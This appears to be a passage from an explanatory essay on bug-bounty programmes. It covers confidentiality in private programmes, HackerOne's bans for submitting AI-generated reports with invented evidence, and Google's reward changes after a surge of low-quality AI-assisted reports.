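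Confidentiality agreements restrict testers further. People who join the private programmes can look for faults that the public bounties exclude, but other users may never learn what they found. In this respect, these testers are more like contractors than an outside community.

Researchers can also lose access to the platform they report through. HackerOne permanently bans people for a third offence of misusing AI tools, according to an unofficial account, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Offences include invented evidence, missing proof and mass submission of poor reports. The penalty protects the people who sort reports, and waiting until the third offence leaves some room for honest mistakes. But companies increasingly accept security reports only through such platforms, so a banned researcher who later finds a real flaw may have no official way to report it.

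Bounties are also becoming more selective. In May 2026 Google changed its Android and Chrome rewards after AI tools produced a surge of reports, many of them poor. It raised some top payments and put more weight on quality and real-world effect, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). If agent makers do the same, skilled specialists will earn more, and ordinary users with a real but poorly documented problem will have to rely on the free public trackers. Software may close their reports there before anyone at the company replies.
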